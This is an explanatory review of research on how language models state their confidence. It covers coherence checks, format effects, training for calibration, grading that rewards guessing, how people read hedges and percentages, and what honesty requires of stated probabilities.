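Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten coherence checks to forecasts of real events. They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, this is

$$-2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

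The profit is zero when $p + q = 1$. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. For 89% and 1%, the sum is also 10 points off, but the profit is about 0.057 because errors near 0 and 1 matter more to a bettor.

The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed five of the checks and how strongly the size of violations correlated with Brier scores across the forecasting models. A correlation near 1 means that less coherent models were also less accurate.

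| Check | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation, market | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A and B" is within its limits | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" is within its limits | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

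The model failed the rewording check about as often as the negation check, so its failures on negation may have little to do with the word "not". Any change of wording, or perhaps just asking again, could produce a similar mismatch. To find out, a researcher would have to measure how much the answers vary when identical questions are repeated, and subtract that variation.

The conditional probability check was the best predictor of accuracy on market questions and a good one on news questions. The negation check was a moderate predictor on market questions, but on news questions the models that did worse on it tended to have better Brier scores. These correlations are uncertain because so few models were tested, and they probably partly reflect stronger models being better at both giving coherent probabilities and forecasting. The models are from 2024, and GPT-5's probabilities for complementary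 questions suggest that newer ones may do better.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them coherent. Their program generated related questions, collected the model's forecasts and replaced them with the closest coherent set. This reduced violations of the rules it enforced, but it didn't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other checks. Making forecasts coherent guarantees only a small gain in accuracy, averaged over an event and its negation. If the model's forecast for the original question was better than its forecast for the negation, mixing the two makes the original forecast worse.

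### One claim, three formats

The tests so far kept the response format fixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026) varied it in the experiment where confidence in four mutually exclusive options added up to roughly 198% to 315%. The researchers presented each option in turn, either as the model's own answer or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence by asking for a percentage, by asking for one of seven labels from "very low" to "very high", and by asking whether the answer was true and taking the token probability of "true".

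When the option came from the user, the totals were lower but still too high, at roughly 135% to 243%. The table shows averages for six open models.

| Format | ECE, model's answer | ECE, user's answer | Extra confidence in the model's answer, per option | Extra, over four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.288 | 0.190 | 15.8 points | 63 points |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 18.1 points | 72 points |
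| Words | 0.501 | 0.240 | 26.8 points | 107 points |

The paper gives the totals only as ranges, but the last column shows which formats had the lowest and highest totals. The lowest, 198% and 135%, differ by 63 points, which matches the true-or-false format, and the highest, 315% and 243%, differ by 72 points, which matches the percentage format. The totals for words were in between.

The format greatly changed how much confidence the same models reported in the same options. Percentages were the worst calibrated of the three formats, whoever had given the answer. The comparison between percentages and words depends partly on the scoring, which counted "very high" as 100% and "very low" as 0%. The true-or-false figure is a token probability, which the model never stated.

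Confidence expressed in words also varied the most with whose answer the model was rating. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2 gave its own answers 22 points more confidence than the user's when it used words, 11 more with percentages and 8 more with true or false.

A total above 100% is not necessarily incoherent when the answers appear as the model's own. An earlier reply of "B" is reasonable evidence for B, since the model probably had a reason to choose it. These models get about 73% of such questions right. If the only information about each option were that the model had picked it, 73% would be a sensible confidence for each of the four, for a total of about 291%. In this experiment, however, the researchers had picked the answers, including three wrong ones for every question, so treating them as its own choices made the model badly overconfident. The totals for the user's answers are better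 evidence of incoherence, though a model might also treat a user's suggestion as a hint.

### Jev: probabilities without text

Jev, a model released by TypeSafe in September 2026, returns probabilities in a declared format instead of text. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested it on 92 problems with known probabilities, written in a total of 365 equivalent versions. One version might describe 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, while others might use 80,000 and 20,000 or a table with 40 and 10. Overlap with the true value is 1 minus the absolute error, so an average overlap of 0.92 means an average error of 8 percentage points.

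| Answer type | Mean overlap with the true value | Average difference between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.92 | 4 points |
| Ten levels, from "Completely false" to "Completely true" | 0.89 | 7 points |
| Choice between "True" and "False" | 0.76 | 10 points |

The last column shows an effect of description, because only the presentation of the problem changed and the answer type stayed the same. The differences in overlap are mainly evidence of a format effect, but the question also changed slightly. The choice version asked for the "truth status" of a statement, and Jev gave "True" very high probabilities once the true chance reached 50%.

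Porcedda suggests that Jev has a hidden third option, "uncertain", which the choice format leaves out. A correction based on this idea raised the overlap to 0.88. Another possible explanation, based on Wagner and Abend's biased coin, is that Jev is reporting how likely it is to pick "True", which should be nearly 100% whenever "True" is the better pick.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev 160 texts, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. They asked separately whether each label applied, whether it did not apply, whether one of the other two applied, and which of the three applied. The probabilities Jev gave for a label applying and not applying should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by 6.4 points on average, about five times what random variation between repeats would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 114%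 instead of 100%.

Support theory predicts that total. It also predicts that naming the other two labels should make them seem more likely than "not this one", but Jev gave the named version 5 points less. This was a weak test because every question had already listed all three labels. Asking all ten questions in one request didn't make Jev more coherent. Unlike GPT-5, it may not have been able to use one answer when producing the next.

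Li and colleagues also found that question format affected Jev's probabilities. The probability it gave a label in a yes-or-no question differed by an average of 9 percentage points from the one it gave the same label in a three-way choice. Rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to total 100% didn't narrow the gap, so they weren't just uniformly too high.

Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, answered the same questions about labels and their negations. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. The model's stated probabilities missed that total by 12.2 percentage points on average, and its token probabilities missed it by 29.3. The errors also went in opposite directions. Its token probabilities favored "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and "yes" for both in four. Its stated probabilities favored "no" for both in ten pairs and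 "yes" for both in 47.

Still, only 12% of Qwen's stated pairs were off by more than 10 points, compared with 19% of Jev's. This is probably partly because 70% of Qwen's stated probabilities were either 95% or 5%. Those two numbers add up to exactly 100%, so a model that always chooses between them passes the test whenever it gives 95% to one question and 5% to the other.

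## Does the format change the estimate or only the report?

Jev gave the same label different probabilities in a yes-or-no question and a three-way choice. A format could have this effect in two ways. In relabeling, the model has a single estimate and each format distorts it by a fixed rule, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for one temperature. In re-estimation, each format leads the model to form a different estimate. A conversion table can undo only relabeling.

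### Six answers, two explanations

Suppose the model's estimate for an answer is $e$ and the format turns it into the stated probability $f(e)$. If $f$ always increases, then

$$e_1 > e_2 \quad \text{means} \quad f(e_1) > f(e_2)$$

Relabeling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same and recalibration can recover the original estimates. Re-estimation can change that order. In this invented example, a model rates six answers as percentages and then in another format, and the researcher converts the second set of ratings to percentages.

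| Answer | Correct? | Percentage format | Other format, if it relabels | Other format, if it re-estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 90 | 97 | 95 |
| B | yes | 90 | 97 | 70 |
| C | no | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| D | yes | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| E | no | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| F | no | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 50% correct | 75 | 84 | 75 |
| AUROC | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Relabeling, where the format changes only the report, raises overconfidence from 25 to 34 points, but a table that turns 97 into 90, 90 into 80, 80 into 70 and 70 into 60 removes the whole difference. Re-estimation, where the format changes the estimate itself, leaves average confidence at 75, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the format had no effect. No table can undo the re-estimation, because questions A and B both started at 90 and now have 95 and 70.

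But AUROC is an imperfect test. A coarse format can lower it without reversing the order of any two answers. If the model reports "high" for 80 or more and "low" otherwise, AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.67 because answers with the same label are tied. AUROC can also miss a change in order. If A and D swapped their percentages, it would stay at 0.89, since both are correct. A better test would be to ask every question several times in both formats, count the pairs of answers that change order between formats, and subtract the reversals that happen when the format stays the same.

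Published comparisons mostly report AUROC, and the differences between words and numbers are usually small. Tian and colleagues found an average gap of 0.02, and the gain from the 0–20 scale was about as small. The model could produce both differences by relabeling the same estimate with some rounding. Yoon and colleagues found a larger gain for GLM-4 with decimals instead of labeled bins, which is harder to explain this way, although the top bin merges everything from 0.9 to 1. The gain from not answering first looks more like a change in the estimate itself, because the model has different information when it gives its probability.

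Recalibration has its own limits even when the order is right. One common method, Platt scaling, passes every score $s$ through an S-shaped curve with two fitted settings, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports its effect on token probabilities, averaged over 11 models. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.39 to 0.28 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on SciQ.

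### Is there one estimate inside the model?

Relabeling assumes that the model has a single estimate to relabel. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such an estimate in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions. They measured confidence in each answer both by the token probability of the chosen option and by showing the model its own answer and having it pick one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

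If token confidence and stated confidence were simple relabelings of one estimate, they should agree closely on which answers were doubtful. Their correlation was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Bunching at a few labels would lower it somewhat, but Gemma's internal activity suggests that bunching doesn't fully explain the gap. A linear formula based on the activity just before the answer predicted 58% of the variation in token confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence, much more than either measure predicted of the other.

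The internal state therefore seems to contain more than one number, and each measure picks up a different part of it. A change of format could then do something between relabeling and re-estimation, because two formats could draw on different parts of the same state and rank answers differently without any new reasoning about the question. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't test this because they used only one format for stated confidence.

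Kumaran and colleagues found that models' stated confidence is connected to what they do. When the researchers added a fifth option for questions with no clearly correct answer, GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time. Its accuracy was 69% on the questions it still answered, up from 64% when it had to answer all of them. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would skip, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

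They also altered Gemma's internal activity directly. Adding or subtracting a pattern associated with high confidence moved the share of skipped questions between 7% and 66.5%. But they had found the pattern by comparing questions the model strongly favored answering with questions it was closer to skipping, so the pattern could change how often the model skips even if it doesn't represent confidence. They also chose it using token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence has any effect.

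A model can use its confidence without treating it as a percentage. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold. They estimated from a fitted model that, with a threshold of 46%, GPT-4o still declined to answer half the time when its recalibrated token confidence was 80%.

How often a model repeats an answer is another possible sign of what it knows. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models each question 100 times. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the share of replies that gave the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy, while the percentages it stated were too high. This gap fits relabeling, but it doesn't show that the two measures rank questions in the same order.

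Token probabilities can't settle whether the format changes the estimate or only the report, because the text before an answer changes both how high they are and how they rank answers. In Kim and Kang's experiment, average AUROC for the token scores was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The stated probabilities scored 0.702, above the first figure and below the second. A correction fitted to the token scores in one context also failed in the other. Most of the difference between the contexts came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess, so two prompts that don't ask for confidence can still lead to opposite conclusions about whether stated probabilities outperform token scores.

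### Does the wording of the reasoning matter?

A format could also change the estimate by changing what the model writes before it answers. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The researchers then used regression to find phrases in the reasoning that were associated with a high or low token probability for the final answer.

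Some phrases that went with high confidence sound doubtful, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "options hmm". Phrases that went with low confidence included "let check" and "make mistake", as well as "denote" and "subtract", which may just be signs of a math problem.

To find out whether the phrases had any effect, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell for six of the seven models, including Phi-4 mini, where it fell from 0.285 to 0.128. But telling the models to use the same phrases also lowered ECE for five of the seven, including Phi-4 mini, to 0.132. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using them more should have made it worse.

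The instructions also changed the answers. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27% to 50% when it avoided the phrases, and Phi-4 mini's fell from 66% to 25% when it used them. This is good evidence that an instruction about wording can change both an answer and the confidence in it, but poor evidence that any particular phrase is responsible. The evidence is also mainly about token confidence, not stated probabilities. A response format that changes the reasoning could affect stated probabilities in a similar way, but this experiment didn't vary the format.

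### Training a model to state probabilities

If a model already has a usable estimate but reports it badly, a little training should improve the report. Lin and colleagues were the first to train a model to state calibrated probabilities about its own answers. They collected about 10,000 of GPT-3's answers to questions that mostly involved addition and subtraction, and labeled each answer with the model's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 19% of a type right, they labeled all its answers to that type "19%", including its answers to the easy questions.

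They then tested the trained model on new types of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its Brier score was 0.220, better than a constant forecast (0.341) and token probabilities (0.374). On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, about the same as the constant forecast and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

Words worked about as well as numbers for expressing confidence. Lin and colleagues found that the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" did very slightly better than labels running from "lowest" to "highest". This supports the view that the format changes only the report, since training seems able to attach almost any label to whatever estimate the model has. With 50 examples in the prompt and no training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the trained model. It can't have learned much about the difficulty of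 arithmetic from 50 examples, so it probably had relevant information already.

A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 learned a few rules, such as that long numbers are harder. Lin and colleagues tested a formula that used only the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. It was nearly as good on questions with several right answers, scoring 0.297 against 0.290 for the trained model, but clearly worse on multiplication and division, at 0.177 against 0.127. (The trained model's scores in this comparison differ from the 0.220 and 0.155 reported elsewhere in the paper.)

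Newer methods reward the model for good probabilities instead of giving it labels to copy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, examines several of them. One gives an answer this reward, where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated probability:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence receives a reward of −0.81, while one stated with 0.2 confidence receives −0.04. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, ECE fell, but the model kept reporting a few high values and AUROC stayed flat during training. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on one hard set of math problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

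The model learns only from the values it outputs. Suppose it outputs 0.95 in 99% of its answers. All other values together make up the remaining 1%, so the reward gives it little information about them. The paper proves that if one value has probability $1 - \varepsilon$, the total push on the model's preferences among values is at most $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.02 here.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on a wider spread of confidence values before using the reward. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6, the true success rate. They then picked equal numbers of examples for each target value. For wrong answers, they trained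 the model only on the confidence, so that it wouldn't learn the faulty reasoning.

They tried this with four response formats. All the training was on math, while the "Other" questions in the table cover trivia, reading and general reasoning.

| Format | ECE on math, reward only | ECE on math, fine-tuned first | ECE on other, reward only | ECE on other, fine-tuned first | AUROC on math, reward only | AUROC on math, fine-tuned first |
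|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal, steps of 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.086 | 0.328 | 0.182 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Decimal, steps of 0.05 | 0.141 | 0.121 | 0.328 | 0.193 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Digit from 0 to 9 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.167 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Low, medium or high | 0.177 | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The gain held for fine decimals, the coarse grid, single digits and words, though ECE on math barely changed with single digits. Despite the flat training curve, reward alone also improved discrimination in the main results, raising AUROC on math from 0.72 for the untrained model to 0.82.

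After fine-tuning, the formats differ much as they would if the model made the same estimate each time and rounded it to the scale it was given. Steps of 0.01 and 0.05 separate right from wrong answers equally well, and single digits do slightly worse. With three labels, AUROC drops from 0.86 to 0.80. Rounding would account for most of that drop, since even well-placed cut-offs would lower AUROC to about 0.82 if confidence follows normal curves. Rounding doesn't explain the ECEs as well. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 changes a probability by at most 0.025, but ECE on math was 0.035 higher with steps of 0.05 than with steps of 0.01. The difference may come from the binning or from separate training runs.

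### When the prompt is reworded

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested whether small changes in wording move stated probabilities as much as a change of format does. It gave a model the same questions with ten versions of the instructions and compared the model's confidence whenever its answers had the same meaning. Stated confidence hardly moved, with an average standard deviation of about 1 percentage point on SciQ and 2 on PopQA.

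A model that stated 95% confidence every time would pass this test perfectly, so the paper also compares different answers to the same question. On SciQ, stated confidence differed by only 3 points more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On PopQA, it differed by 7 points more. For token probabilities, the corresponding figures were 17 points on SciQ and 20 on PopQA.

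Kim and Kang found something similar when they supplied the answers themselves. On average, models gave a correct answer only 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. Using the standard form of a correct answer instead of another accepted name made a bigger difference, raising confidence by 11 points on TriviaQA.

Steady stated probabilities don't prove that the underlying estimate is steady, because a model that mostly uses three values can change its estimate slightly and still print the same number. Probabilities that have been steady can also shift when the question itself changes. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, o1-mini failed more than half the checks that compared a forecasting question with a reworded version.

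Ordinary calibration measures can miss a model's failure to assess its own answer. In a simulation from *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a forecaster that used the true difficulty of each question but not the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its estimates can help people decide which questions to check, but they can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

### Why tests reward guessing

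Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame part of models' overconfidence on the way developers grade them. Some errors are hard to avoid in the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after that stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than saying "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero.

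In the 2024 SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o tried to answer 99% of the questions and got 38.2% of all questions right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried 65%, with 28.9% of all questions right and 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o is clearly ahead on accuracy, but Claude is ahead if each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, with −7.2 points per hundred questions against −22.6.

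With a penalty of $k$ points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only if

$$p - k(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, about work he co-authored, Vempala proposes giving one point for a right answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. With a penalty of 9 points, an example Wei and colleagues use, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for false statements can't outweigh many that reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the case against accuracy-based grading again.

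The argument is convincing about whether a model should answer, but it applies less to the percentage stated with the answer. A grader that ignores the percentage gives the model no reason to make it accurate, but doesn't reward exaggeration either. The training results in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* fit this. When Qwen3-8B was rewarded only for right answers, its ECE fell slightly on math, from 0.344 to 0.315, and rose on other questions, from 0.469 to 0.515.

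Penalizing wrong answers wouldn't fully solve this. With a penalty of 9 points, whether a model should answer depends only on whether its chance of being right is above 90%, so distinguishing 91% from 99% doesn't improve its score. To reward that distinction, the grader has to score the stated probability, for example with the Brier score.

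## What readers take from a stated probability, and honest reporting

Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead readers if they misunderstand what it means or judge the answer mainly by the surrounding text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well models convey their uncertainty to readers. Three models answered questions and explained their answers. Participants read the explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the token probability that the researchers used to measure the model's confidence.

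| Model and questions | AUROC, model's token probability | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they were far too confident in the models. The overconfidence is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to 55%.

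### Hedges and long explanations

In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words. The shortest gave only the opening phrase and the answer, and had a median of about nine words.

People's confidence followed the hedges, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text didn't help them judge whether the answers were correct. Average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the hedge alone.

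Those figures are low partly because the hedges had nothing to do with the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked only at the cases where the hedge matched the token probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the models' default explanations, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. However, no participant used an assistant whose hedges were consistently informative, and people might pay more attention to hedges once they had learned to trust them.

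Better estimates of the model's accuracy didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They knew too little about the topics to improve on the answers they doubted. A stated probability should help more when readers can look something up or ask an expert.

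### Labels, percentages and counts

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of showing confidence on 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each person saw a chatbot answer one question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Depending on their group, people saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, a confidence of 85% or 30%, a more prominent label, or a hedge in the text with source icons. One other group saw only source icons, and another saw no indicator.

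People trusted answers with labels slightly more than answers with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. How the chatbot showed confidence made no significant difference to how accurate people thought its answers were. The level of confidence did make a significant difference, but a small one, with high-confidence answers averaging 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers 3.62. Even the low-confidence answers were rated above the midpoint, which is strange if people took 30% to mean that the answer was probably wrong.

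Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight AI users suggest that readers may interpret a stated probability in different ways. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but the differences matter for something like a drug dose, where "85% of this answer is true" and "this answer has an 85% chance of being true" call for different precautions.

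The experiment can't show which format is most useful, because the chatbot's confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. "High" also doesn't mean the same probability as 85%. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which users see the same chatbot probabilities as words, percentages or counts.

Some evidence from skin cancer screening favors stating probabilities as counts. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a study by Cao and colleagues in which a frequency format helped people adjust their reliance on an AI system more appropriately and reduced confirmation bias. Counts may suit screening especially well, because many similar patients are easier to picture than a hundred cases similar to a question about who won a particular battle.

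Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a format that just makes people more cautious doesn't achieve it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which hedging lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving accuracy. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens instead made people agree with the AI more often, but didn't help them find errors.

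### Confident answers in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, calculated what they call overreliance risk by multiplying two rates. For the first, they had models answer MMLU questions with an expression of certainty or uncertainty, and calculated how often the confident answers were wrong. For the second, they showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and measured how often people chose to rely on the reply rather than look up the answer themselves.

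| Language | People relied on confident replies | Confident answers wrong, GPT-4o | Risk, GPT-4o | Confident answers wrong, Llama 3.1 8B | Risk, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% | 38% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% | 63% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% | 77% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% | 70% | 55% |

"Overreliance" is a harsh word for the GPT-4o results. Its confident English answers were right 89% of the time, and many people would sensibly accept that accuracy to avoid looking up a fact such as a country's capital. Llama's results are more worrying because its confident Japanese answers were right 30% of the time, about the same as its Japanese answers overall (31%), so readers couldn't use the confident wording to pick out answers that were more likely to be right.

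The exact risks depend on the assumption that people would rely on the MMLU answers as often as they did on the geography replies. In real use, readers would also see the whole answer and might notice when it was wrong.

The Japanese results suggest that hedges shouldn't be translated word for word. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think". The extra hedging didn't protect readers, because the same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English.

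Leaving out confidence also affects how much readers rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on answers with no stated confidence even more than on answers that express certainty.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty when needed. It also forbids lying by omission, defined as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. A model that has a usable estimate of 60% but leaves it out of its answer arguably withholds such information, since readers treat unqualified answers as confident. It is much less clear whether the model does so deliberately.

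In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), whose standards of honesty the company describes as high. According to independent notes on the document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic counts being "calibrated" as part of honesty when it tests whether its models follow the constitution.

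A model can fall short of these norms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models meet it. *SpecEval* (2025) covers 16 models from six developers and reports compliance gaps of up to 20% against the developers' published rules. Those rules cover many subjects, so the figure doesn't show how often models misstate their confidence.

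Asking a model to be calibrated and forthright also doesn't settle what it should do if its percentage and its count disagree.

### Official meanings for "likely"

Some institutions have tried to remove disagreement about what probability words mean by assigning each word a range of probabilities. Intelligence Community Directive 203 does this for American intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for climate reports.

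| Expression | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Intelligence analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call it "likely". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A model trained on both kinds of report has no single official definition of these terms to follow, and a user who asks about the climate may not know which scale the model is using.

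Readers don't follow the tables closely. David Budescu, Han-Hui Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood sentences from IPCC reports. People read the probability expressions as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings came closer to the official ranges when the sentences included the numbers, which is consistent with Mandel and Irwin's findings.

The topic can also change the probability that people take a word to mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, gives the example that people take "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two are equally common. A table that gives each word a single probability range can't account for this.

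### Must every format give the same probability?

There is a simple argument that honesty requires the same probability in every format:

1. An honest speaker doesn't give listeners a false impression of how sure the speaker is.
2. A stated probability tells listeners how likely the speaker thinks a claim is.
3. "75%", "3 in 4" and "3 to 1 on" state the same probability.
4. At any one time, the speaker has one probability for the claim.

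If all four are true, someone who honestly says "75%" must also be willing to say "3 in 4". Saying "4 in 5" instead would give a false impression, unless the speaker is obviously rounding. The requirement is looser for verbal terms, since the speaker only needs a word that listeners will take to include 75%.

The third premise is arithmetic and the first is hard to reject, but the fourth is doubtful for language models. Kumaran and colleagues found signs that a model's internal state contains more than one measure of confidence. If a percentage and a count draw on different measures, the answers "75%" and "4 in 5" from the same model may each be accurate reports, and it would be unfair to call that lying.

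The reader still has a reason to complain, because averaging the two probabilities is guaranteed to lower the average squared error, as it is with a claim and its negation. For 75% and 80%, though, the reduction is only about 0.0006. A stronger reason to want the formats to agree is that users make decisions with these numbers and usually see only one format.

The fourth premise does allow a speaker to change their mind. If being asked for a count reminds a forecaster of similar cases they had overlooked, the new estimate may be better, and an honest person would then correct the earlier percentage. A chatbot can't correct a percentage it gave a user in another conversation, so its developer has to find out which format produces the better estimate.

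Agreement between formats isn't enough for honesty, since a model can be equally overconfident in all of them.

### Advice, reference classes and false precision

One objection is that words do more than state probabilities. Teigen and Brun showed that "some possibility" encourages people to try a treatment, while "quite uncertain" discourages them. Ulmer and colleagues add that people hedge to be polite, so a teacher who tells a student "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be certain of it.

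The teacher's "might" is an exception to the second premise because it doesn't report a probability, and it gives a model no reason to state different probabilities in different formats. The treatment example shows that a speaker can get the probability right and still mislead. A doctor who thinks a treatment has a 30% chance of working could say "some possibility" in order to sell it. Adding the number would at least let the patient separate the estimate from the encouragement.

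I find the objection about counts more serious. A reader who sees "4 in 5" may ask what the five are. If they are companies with the same credit rating, the count can honestly differ from the probability for one company, because the model may have information that this company has just lost its largest customer. The answer should then explain that the two numbers describe different things. But if the count only restates the probability for the one company, it should match the percentage. Brenner and colleagues' participants gave practically the same numbers for one student and for many when they had the same information about both.

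The remaining objection is that numbers can suggest precision that isn't there. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners treat 50 as approximate but 52 as exact, so a model that says 73% may seem to have calculated that figure. This is a good reason to round or give a range, which a speaker can do in any numerical format. The objection is only weak support for using words instead, because a reader who has to act on "likely" still has to guess a number.

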